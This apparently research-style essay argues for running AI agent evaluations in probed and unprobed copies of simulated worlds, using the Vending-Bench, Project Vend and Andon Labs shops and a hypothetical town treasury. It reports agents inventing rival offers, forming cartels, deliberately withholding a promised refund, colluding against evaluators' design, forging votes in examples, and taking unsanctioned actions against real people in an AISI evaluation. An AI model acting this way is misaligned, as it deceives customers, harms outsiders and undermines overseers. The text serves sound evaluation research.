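The first well-known case was a small automated shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran for about a month in 2025. Anthropic's *Project Vend* presents it as the next step after the original Vending-Bench. The prompt, quoted at length in Willison's *Project Vend* (2025), told the agent to make a profit by stocking popular products and warned it against excessively large orders. The quoted text did not mention doing whatever it takes. Anthropic also told the agent that it could sell more unusual things than snacks and drinks.

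In 2026, the company rented a shop on Union Street in San Francisco and, in Petersson's words, told an AI to "do whatever you want" with it. It did much the same with a café in Stockholm and several radio stations. Distill Intelligence's *Andon Labs* names the two retail agents as Luna, which ran the shop, and Mona, which ran the café.

Luna ran first on Claude Sonnet 4.6, then on Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Between early March and late June, the store made 512 sales and took in $17,194. Running the models cost $15,744. The store's bank balance fell from about $100,000 to $66,612, partly because of the rent.

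The published accounts of the simulated and real businesses overlap less than one might expect:

| Where it appeared | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Real businesses only | Advertising jobs, interviewing people by phone and hiring them |
| | Telling a customer how to use a 99% discount that the customer claimed to have |
| | Refusing a free item to an influencer who offered to advertise the café to 17,000 followers |
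| | Defending the café's opening hours because it made no sales while closed |
| Simulation only | Forming cartels and breaking truces |
| | Inventing offers from rival suppliers |
| | Promising a refund and deliberately not paying it |
| Both | Losing money to people who mislead the agent |
| | Ordering too much or too little stock |
| | Making promises to customers that the agent did not keep |

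The last row covers two different failures. Opus 4.6 chose not to pay Bonnie, whereas the office shop's agent, according to Radio Royal's *Claude Opus 4.6*, hallucinated so badly that it once promised to meet customers in person, which it couldn't have done.

The top part of the table is the best evidence for Chen and colleagues. Agents in Vending-Bench can't hire a barista, because the simulation doesn't include any. Leaving actions open only helps if the software can carry them out and respond to them. Email greatly widens the range of possible actions, since an agent can use it to propose almost anything, but a simulated correspondent still can't come in to work.

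The entries under "simulation only" have a similar explanation. A cartel needs competitors, and Luna had no rival AI shop nearby to contact.

The table is not a controlled comparison, because the models, dates, prompts and opportunities all differ. The closest match is Opus 4.7, which engaged in deceptive and power-seeking business practices in Vending-Bench and also ran the San Francisco store for a while. Petersson mentions no such behaviour at the store. The model may have behaved better with real people, it may have had less to gain, or nobody may have discovered the misconduct yet.

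Even comparisons within one real business are difficult. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost about $6,000 running the café, and the results improved somewhat after GPT-5.5 took over. But only Gemini had to deal with the rush that followed newspaper coverage of the opening. Petersson says the environment is too messy to tell which model was better.

Vending-Bench 2 also draws on lessons from real deployments, according to Epoch AI, which describes its difficult suppliers, failed deliveries and refund demands as real-world messiness. People's unprompted behaviour towards a real vending machine presumably helped the designers decide what should happen in the simulation. When a simulated customer asked for a refund, one of these planned events, Opus 4.6 responded in a way the designers did not anticipate. In this case, a fixed event produced a surprise that, under premise 3, it should have crowded out.

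### The goal and the email account

Nearly all the misconduct in Vending-Bench made money, but the motive came from the goal in the prompt rather than from the score. Vending-Bench tells the agent to maximise the same number that it measures, so the goal and the score happen to coincide. A score can't influence agents that don't know about it, like those in Emergence World.

A motive isn't enough, though. If the agent had negotiated by choosing a price from a menu, it couldn't have invented a rival's offer, however strong its motive for a discount. If the software had paid refunds automatically, Bonnie would have got her $3.50.

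Comparing the solo and competitive versions gives some idea of what openness contributes. The goal is essentially the same in both, but the Arena adds other agents that can respond. Agents there formed cartels, broke truces and tried to control a rival's supplies, kinds of behaviour that could not have appeared without rivals.

The other half of the experiment would be to remove the goal. The real businesses had looser instructions, and their best-known surprises were mostly errors of judgement rather than misconduct. This fits the idea that a strict profit goal makes surprises more likely to involve cheating, but we would see the same pattern if Gemini were just gullible.

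The town would allow a proper test. An evaluator could run it in four ways, with or without an instruction to make the treasury as rich as possible, and with either a menu or free text for the treasurer's replies:

| | Menu of replies | Free text and normal tools |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction to get rich | Little room for surprise | Surprises due to openness alone |
| Instruction to get rich | Can change how often the treasurer pays, but little else | Surprises due to both |

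If forged votes were common only in the bottom right-hand town, this behaviour would require both the goal and the openness. The vending machine results suggest that this is the most likely outcome for misconduct. Harmless oddities, such as going to the bar for lunch, should appear throughout the right-hand column.

In a more serious case, METR, which studies the capabilities and behaviour of AI agents, reported in August 2026 that agents in a scored cybersecurity evaluation had organised among themselves, although the evaluators had meant them to work separately. The fixed score did not prevent this, but the designers cannot take credit for it, because they had not planned the opening that the agents used. Evaluators should close such openings when they find them, even though this will make the next run less surprising. Anyone who wants to study how agents organise can deliberately give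 them a safe way to communicate.

### How a surprise wears out

A behaviour doesn't stay unanticipated for long, because evaluators who have seen it once can prepare a way to measure it. Price-fixing was a surprise in February 2026, but by June Andon Labs was counting the runs in which it occurred. In July, a run without a cartel would have been more interesting than a run with one.

One of the radio stations went through the same change faster. A listener asked its Gemini DJ for "Erika", a marching song of the Nazi-era German army. The DJ played it, then apologised on air after other listeners explained the history. Petersson calls this an "N equals one problem", because nobody can run a million radio stations to see how often it happens.

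So Andon Labs copied the station, with its real history, into a simulation and repeated the request 25 times with each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 refused every time, although 25 refusals are compatible with a model that would play it up to 11% of the time. The request is now a fixed probe that will not surprise the company again, but the company can use it to compare models, which it could not do with the original incident.

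A fixed world also runs short of new surprises. If behaviour i has a chance pᵢ of appearing in any given run, and the runs are independent, then

expected number of new behaviours in run n = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

Suppose one model in the town has 10 common oddities, each with a 50% chance of appearing in a run, and 100 rare ones, each with a 2% chance.

| Run | New common oddities | New rare oddities |
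|---|---|---|
| 1st | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| 2nd | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 5th | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| 20th | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| 50th | 0.0 | 0.7 |

Nearly all the common odd behaviours have appeared after five runs, so an evaluator might conclude that the town will produce nothing new. Rare ones keep appearing for much longer, but evaluators will notice them only if they are still reading the logs by the fiftieth run. The probabilities are invented, but any mixture of common and rare behaviours will show a similar pattern.

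Replacing the model changes all the probabilities at once, which is probably why Vending-Bench kept producing surprises from February to September. The best average so far, $15,515 for GPT-6 Astra, is about a quarter of the $63,000 that Andon Labs thinks a good human strategy could earn, so future models may still use strategies that no current model has generated or managed to carry out.

Evaluators can estimate when a world is running out of new behaviours with a method ecologists use to judge how many species they have yet to see. They divide the number of behaviours that have appeared in exactly one run by the total number of runs. If ten runs of the town have produced eight such behaviours, an eleventh run should add about 0.8 new ones. If they have produced only one, it should add about 0.1, and the evaluator would do better to try a new model or give the agents a new kind of action.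 A new letter from the merchant would hardly help if the agents could still only answer "pay" or "refuse".

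## Running probed and unprobed worlds side by side

Andon Labs came across the radio request at a real station and measured it in simulated copies of that station. The second reply to the argument against standardising is to do this routinely. The evaluator splits the runs of a world into two arms. The free-running arm gets no probes, and the evaluator reads its logs for behaviour nobody anticipated. The probed arm is the same except that it receives probes, and the evaluator uses it to measure how often a behaviour occurs.

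Running unprobed worlds alongside probed ones answers premise 3 directly, because probes can't displace anything in a run that has none. In the probed worlds, models may still overfit to the probes or recognise them as tests.

A short search of recent papers found no published evaluation that uses both arms to test models in an agent world. One may exist, but for now the full design is best treated as a proposal, although most of its parts already exist separately.

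### Ten worlds without a goal

The nearest published case is a free-running arm with careful measurement. Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, put 50 agents with no assigned goal into a world with a public feed, private messages and group workspaces. They ran this world ten times from the same start, for about 700 hours in total. At eleven checkpoints over 65 hours, the software copied every agent, including its memory, and gave the copy personality tests outside the world. The original agents carried on without seeing the questions.

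In all ten worlds, the agents talked widely at first and then settled into a few lasting pairs. Pairs that recurred in at least four worlds were 1.9 times as common as chance would predict, even after allowing for some agents being more sociable than others. Evaluators can therefore estimate how often an unplanned behaviour occurs by running a world many times from the same start, without inserting a probe. Alisch and colleagues report that five worlds are too few to detect the recurring pairs, and so far they have found them with only one combination of model and characters.

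They also restarted a world from a checkpoint after swapping the memories and conversation histories of two agents. Starting with its next turn, each agent behaved like the one whose memory it had received. This is close to probing a copy of a saved world, but the experiment tested the effect of memory. A two-arm evaluation would need many matched runs, with a planned event in only some of them.

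### Copying the town at the end of day 11

In the town with the shared treasury, one pair of runs would go like this:

1. The evaluator runs the town without probes until the end of day 11 and saves its complete state.
2. The software makes two copies of the saved town.
3. On day 12, the merchant's letter reaches the treasurer in one copy. Nothing special happens in the other.
4. Both copies run to day 30 with the same recorded grain prices.
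5. The evaluator counts the same behaviour over the same days in both.

The saved file has to contain much more than the map and the balances. *WhatIf* (2026) describes a tool for exploring policy simulations. After every round, the tool stores each agent's position, decisions, messages and prompt history, along with various counters, so that a copy can resume from exactly that round. If the town's file left out what the treasurer and a neighbour had agreed the night before, the two copies would still match each other, but neither would continue the original town.

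Software can also rebuild the past from a log. *SocioVerse2* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a social science platform that repeats the recorded actions of an earlier run without calling the language model. At a chosen step it starts calling the model again, with a planned event in one branch and none in the other. In the paper's example, an eight-step simulation of how opinions spread, both branches replay the first four steps and one gets a media campaign at step 5. Because the replayed actions come from the log, the method doesn't rely on the model producing the same words twice, which it might well fail to do.

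### Two untouched copies also drift apart

Zhang and colleagues attribute any difference between the two branches to the intervention alone, because the branches share a population, a random seed and a past. That claim is too strong for a single pair of towns, because random sampling would also make two copies without a letter drift apart. A vote forged on day 20 may therefore have nothing to do with the merchant. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) warns that a fork from a saved state doesn't by itself establish a cause. Researchers still need to repeat the runs and state their assumptions and what else might explain the result.

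The drift can be large. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, built a forecasting benchmark on Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which the game's own AI plays the civilisations. From each suitable saved game, they ran four continuations:

- an untouched control
- a second untouched run, as a check
- a run with a real change, for example to a civilisation's treasury
- a run with a placebo, meaning a change too small or too irrelevant to matter

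Li and colleagues compared the changed game with the rerun control rather than the original history, because reloading a game can itself change which random numbers it uses. The benchmark scores predictions of how much a change will matter, with 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for predicting no effect. They estimate that even a forecaster who knew everything except the future random draws would score only 0.39.

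A placebo would be useful in the town too, such as a letter in which the merchant introduces himself and asks for nothing. If the treasurer forged votes as often after that letter as after the tempting one, the evaluator would know that the temptation wasn't responsible. But a placebo arm needs as many runs as either of the others.

### What the letter does to the remaining 18 days

A probe can affect everything that happens after it. If the treasurer pays the merchant, the treasury is 200 coins short and the neighbours may start checking the accounts. Even if the treasurer refuses, the offer stays in its memory and may come up in conversation. Anything odd that happens in the probed town after day 12 could therefore be a consequence of the letter. An evaluator can count that behaviour as a response to the probe or as an existence proof, but needs the unprobed copy to see what the agents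 do undisturbed.

There is some evidence that experience changes agents in ways unrelated to what the experience was about. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) created groups of eight copies of one model and gave each copy a private briefing about a budget. Some groups then discussed the budget for 30 rounds. Before and after, every copy filled in a short personality questionnaire unrelated to budgets. The answers shifted more in the groups that had talked, by about 0.18 points per trait on the rating scale.

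That shift is small, and talking may not be the main reason for it. Copies that wrote to themselves for the same number of model calls shifted about three-quarters as much, and the remaining difference could be chance. But the distinction hardly matters for the town, because a week spent either discussing the merchant's offer or writing private notes about it could affect how the treasurer handles an unrelated request on day 20.

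Some disturbances fade. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) reports that repeatedly adding unrelated passages to agents' prompts over 200 rounds moved the conversation away from its usual content only temporarily. However, the experiment kept the passages out of the agents' stored memories and had only three runs. The merchant's letter, by contrast, enters the treasurer's memory, and the missing coins don't come back by themselves.

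Evaluators who only want to know how the treasurer would answer can avoid the problem as Alisch and colleagues did. They can copy the treasurer alone on day 12, show the copy the letter, record its reply and then delete the copy. This takes a few model calls and leaves the town undisturbed, but it can't show whether the neighbours would have noticed a forged vote or joined in.

### From a forged vote to a probe

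Suppose that someone reading the free-running logs finds that the treasurer forged a sixth vote on day 19 to pay a friend. The evaluator now has an existence proof and wants a rate. That takes five steps:

1. Define the behaviour so that somebody else could count it, for example "the treasurer records a vote that the named agent did not cast".
2. Write a probe that provides the occasion. On day 12, a friend asks for 100 coins when only five agents support the payment.
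3. Decide in advance how many runs to do, which days to count and how to score them.
4. Run new towns, some with the probe and some without.
5. Publish the rates, and retire the probe once developers have had a chance to see it.

The evaluator chose this behaviour because it appeared in the old towns, so step 4 needs new ones. If 100 possible oddities each occur independently in 5% of runs, there is roughly a four-in-five chance that at least one of them will appear in five or more of 30 free runs. That oddity will attract attention, and an evaluator who used the same 30 runs to estimate its rate would report at least 17%, more than three times the true rate. In new runs, the rate would probably fall back towards 5%.

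*CAMO* (2026) describes software that automates part of this process. Given a suspected cause, one language-model agent writes a script that changes a single thing in the simulation, and a second agent runs pairs of simulations that differ only in that change. The system treats the link as confirmed only if the effect appears consistently in the same direction across several configurations. The software is meant to explain how individual actions add up to a collective outcome, not to compare models, but an evaluator could test a suspicion about forged votes in much the same way.

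The unprobed towns in step 4 are the control for the current probe, and the evaluator also searches their logs for unexpected behaviour. If a treasurer in one of them bribes the auditor, the evaluator can probe for bribery in the next round, which will again need new towns.

Keeping an unprobed arm may also help show when a probe no longer works. If a later model forges votes in unprobed towns as often as its predecessor but hardly ever in probed ones, it has probably trained on something similar or recognised the test. A single round is unlikely to settle this. With 30 towns in each arm, a round might produce three forgeries in the unprobed arm and none in the probed arm. Even if the true rates were equal, three forgeries would all land in the same arm about 24% of the time.

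### Planned shocks in Emergence World

Emergence World already has a component that could supply the probes, a facility for staging what Akkil and colleagues call shock events. Some target particular agents, such as phishing, attempts to plant hidden instructions, or privacy breaches. Others affect the whole city, such as a sudden shortage or an infrastructure failure. The platform can also turn one agent into a rogue that deceives or impersonates the others. Akkil and colleagues want to see whether the damage spreads, how the population notices it, and whether the population recovers.

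The two-arm design suits these questions well because recovery is hard to judge without knowing what the city would otherwise have been like. Suppose thefts double in the week after a shortage. They might have doubled anyway as old quarrels worsened. Copies of the same city without the shortage would show how often thefts double anyway.

Running each of the second season's cities with and without the shocks would also separate their effect from that of the new models.

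A shortage might be a better probe than the merchant's letter in that it probably looks less like a test. It affects everybody and doesn't involve a stranger making a suspiciously good offer. But it is harder to score, since there are many reasonable ways to respond to it.

### Sixty towns

Suppose that the evaluator can afford 60 towns and treats them as independent. Thirty receive the probe about the friend and 30 don't. The treasurer forges a vote in 12 of the probed towns and in 3 of the others, so the rates are 40% and 10%. The difference is 30 points, with a 95% margin of error of

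1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6/30 + 0.1 × 0.9/30) ≈ 0.21

or about 21 points either way. The probe almost certainly makes forgery more common, but the true difference could be anywhere from about 9 to 51 points.

The free arm, unlike the probed arm, shows how often the treasurer forges a vote with no encouragement from the evaluator. This happens in about 10% of towns, although with only thirty towns the true rate could plausibly be as low as 2% or as high as 27%. Even so, somebody deciding whether to let the model manage money would want to know that the rate isn't zero.

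The sample here is 60 towns, not 600 agents. Agents who live together influence one another, and Zheng and colleagues conclude that each interacting population is a single observation. If an evaluator calculated a rate per agent and treated the ten agents in each town as separate observations, the margin of error for the same percentages would shrink from 21 points to about 7 without any new evidence.

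Splitting the budget also makes discovery less likely. Thirty free towns have a 79% chance of showing at least one case of a behaviour that occurs in 5% of runs. If all 60 were free, the chance would be 95%. The split doesn't have to be even, however:

| Free towns | Probed towns | Chance of seeing a 5% behaviour in the free towns | Margin on the difference, at rates of 10% and 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
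| 20 | 40 | 64% | 20 points |
| 30 | 30 | 79% | 21 points |
| 40 | 20 | 87% | 23 points |
| 50 | 10 | 92% | 31 points |
| 60 | 0 | 95% | no comparison |

Moving ten towns from the probed arm to the free arm improves the chance of discovery by 8 points and widens the margin by less than 3. An evaluator who cares about surprises should probably choose 40 free towns and 20 probed ones. Moving more towns than that quickly weakens the comparison.

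Copying saved towns reduces the simulation time needed. Sixty separate towns of 30 days use 1,800 town-days. If the evaluator runs 30 towns to the end of day 11 and then copies each one, every pair shares its first 11 days, and the total falls to 1,470. The 330 town-days saved are enough to run 11 more free towns. With 41 free towns, the chance of seeing the 5% behaviour rises to 88%.

The two copies in a pair are no longer independent, which can help the comparison. If the three free towns with a forgery were all paired with probed towns that also had one, the margin would fall from 21 points to about 16. The evaluator shouldn't make all 60 copies from one saved town. That would take even less computation, but the results would only show what follows from a single history, in which the treasurer might happen to have fallen out with everyone by day 11.

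### Cost, thin arms and uneven reading

Running sixty towns takes a lot of computation. With ten agents each making 50 model calls a day, 1,470 town-days require 735,000 calls, and comparing two models requires twice as many. Li and colleagues could collect 7,104 continuations partly because no language model was playing. Alisch and colleagues did use a language model, and ran it on 32 Nvidia H100 processors.

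Somebody with money for five towns would do better to run all five without probes than to divide them into probed and unprobed arms. They should read the logs thoroughly and leave the measuring to a later study.

Thirty unprobed towns will miss many rare behaviours. A behaviour that occurs in 2% of runs has only a 45% chance of appearing in at least one of them, compared with 70% for 60 towns. The probed towns can make up some of the loss if they are separate runs and not copies, because their first 11 days are also free of probes. But the deceptions in the Claude city took more than a week to develop, and a behaviour that takes three weeks will not appear in those 11 days.

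If readers notice only half the cases, the 79% chance falls to 53%. Comparing two arms can also introduce bias. Readers know that something is supposed to happen on day 12 in a probed town and will watch the treasurer closely from then on, whereas a forged vote in a free town could be anywhere. Suppose that forgery occurs in 20% of towns in both arms, and readers catch every case in the probed towns but only half in the free ones. They will report rates of 20% and 10% and wrongly conclude that the probe doubled the rate.

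Software can check every town for forged votes by comparing the recorded votes with the votes cast. Behaviour that takes judgement to identify is harder to check. The evaluator can at least have people read the same days in both arms without telling them which towns received a probe, although the letter will often reveal this. Neither method works for behaviour that nobody has described yet, so the search for surprises will remain uneven.

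Prompts still shape what agents do in the free-running arm. Removing the merchant leaves in place a job description that tells an agent to start fights. This does little harm to the comparison, since both arms have the same prompts, but it limits discovery. Using several casts in the free arm would help, provided each probed town still has an unprobed twin with the same cast.

Van Duijn and colleagues point out that it is also hard to tell behaviour that arises between agents from behaviour the model picked up in training. To separate the two, the evaluator could have each agent work alone as a control, as Zheng and colleagues did.

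### Worlds connected to the live internet

An agent on the live internet can harm people who never agreed to take part. An evaluator who uses a probe has at least thought about what might follow. A free-running arm is meant to reveal behaviour nobody predicted, so nobody can list in advance everything that should be blocked. The 79% chance of seeing a 5% behaviour also applies to harmful behaviour.

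In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed a case of this kind. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity evaluation with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off some of the developers' safety filters. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of discovering the problem. It says the attempts were unsuccessful and that it has found no evidence of real-world harm.

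The agents had a set task, so this was not an open-ended world. AISI advises caution in interpreting what happened. Almost all the actions came from one model, and in some runs faulty instructions had led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. AISI also can't yet say how far the agents understood that the people were real. But it had not anticipated behaviour of this extent and severity, and the purpose of a free-running arm is to find behaviour that evaluators haven't anticipated.

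Some agents left material online that agents in other runs found and used. Runs that share the internet are therefore not fully independent, so we shouldn't assume that the 8% rate (ten of 122 runs) would hold elsewhere.

The obvious remedy is containment. AISI is introducing monitoring that can block an action during an evaluation, along with finer controls on network access. Emergence World's operator can cut off the live inputs altogether.

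Containment makes the free arm less realistic, though. Akkil and colleagues argue that live signals reproduce something a closed simulation can't, because they make agents respond to events the operator didn't write. A sealed town also gives its agents more reason to suspect that nothing in it is real. And it rules out some behaviour, just as no agent in Andon Labs' simulated shop could have hired a barista. AISI says it wants its new controls to preserve realism, which suggests that it also sees the loss of realism as a problem.

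For the measuring half of the design, this objection matters less than it might seem, because a live world can't be copied properly anyway. The saved file can restore the treasurer's memory but not the state of the internet. Two copies of the AI Village would log in to the same Google accounts, read each other's emails, and perhaps send one charity two contradictory requests. So the paired comparison needs recorded inputs and simulated correspondents, whatever the evaluator thinks about safety. Both arms lose the same realism, so the difference between them is still informative, though only about contained towns.

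Discovery suffers more, and there evaluators must choose between safety and realism. A partial compromise is to let information in but not out. The agents could read real news that the evaluator fetches for them, while simulated people answer their letters. This would keep much of the outside world's variety but miss anything that depends on how real people respond.

If an evaluator wants to study that as well, a few live runs would be easier to justify than 30. Somebody would have to watch them and be able to stop an action before it reaches an outsider. This supervision makes the runs less free, and a handful will miss most rare behaviour. But anything they reveal can go through the same five steps, and the evaluator can measure it in contained copies that simulate the friend, the merchant and the charity.
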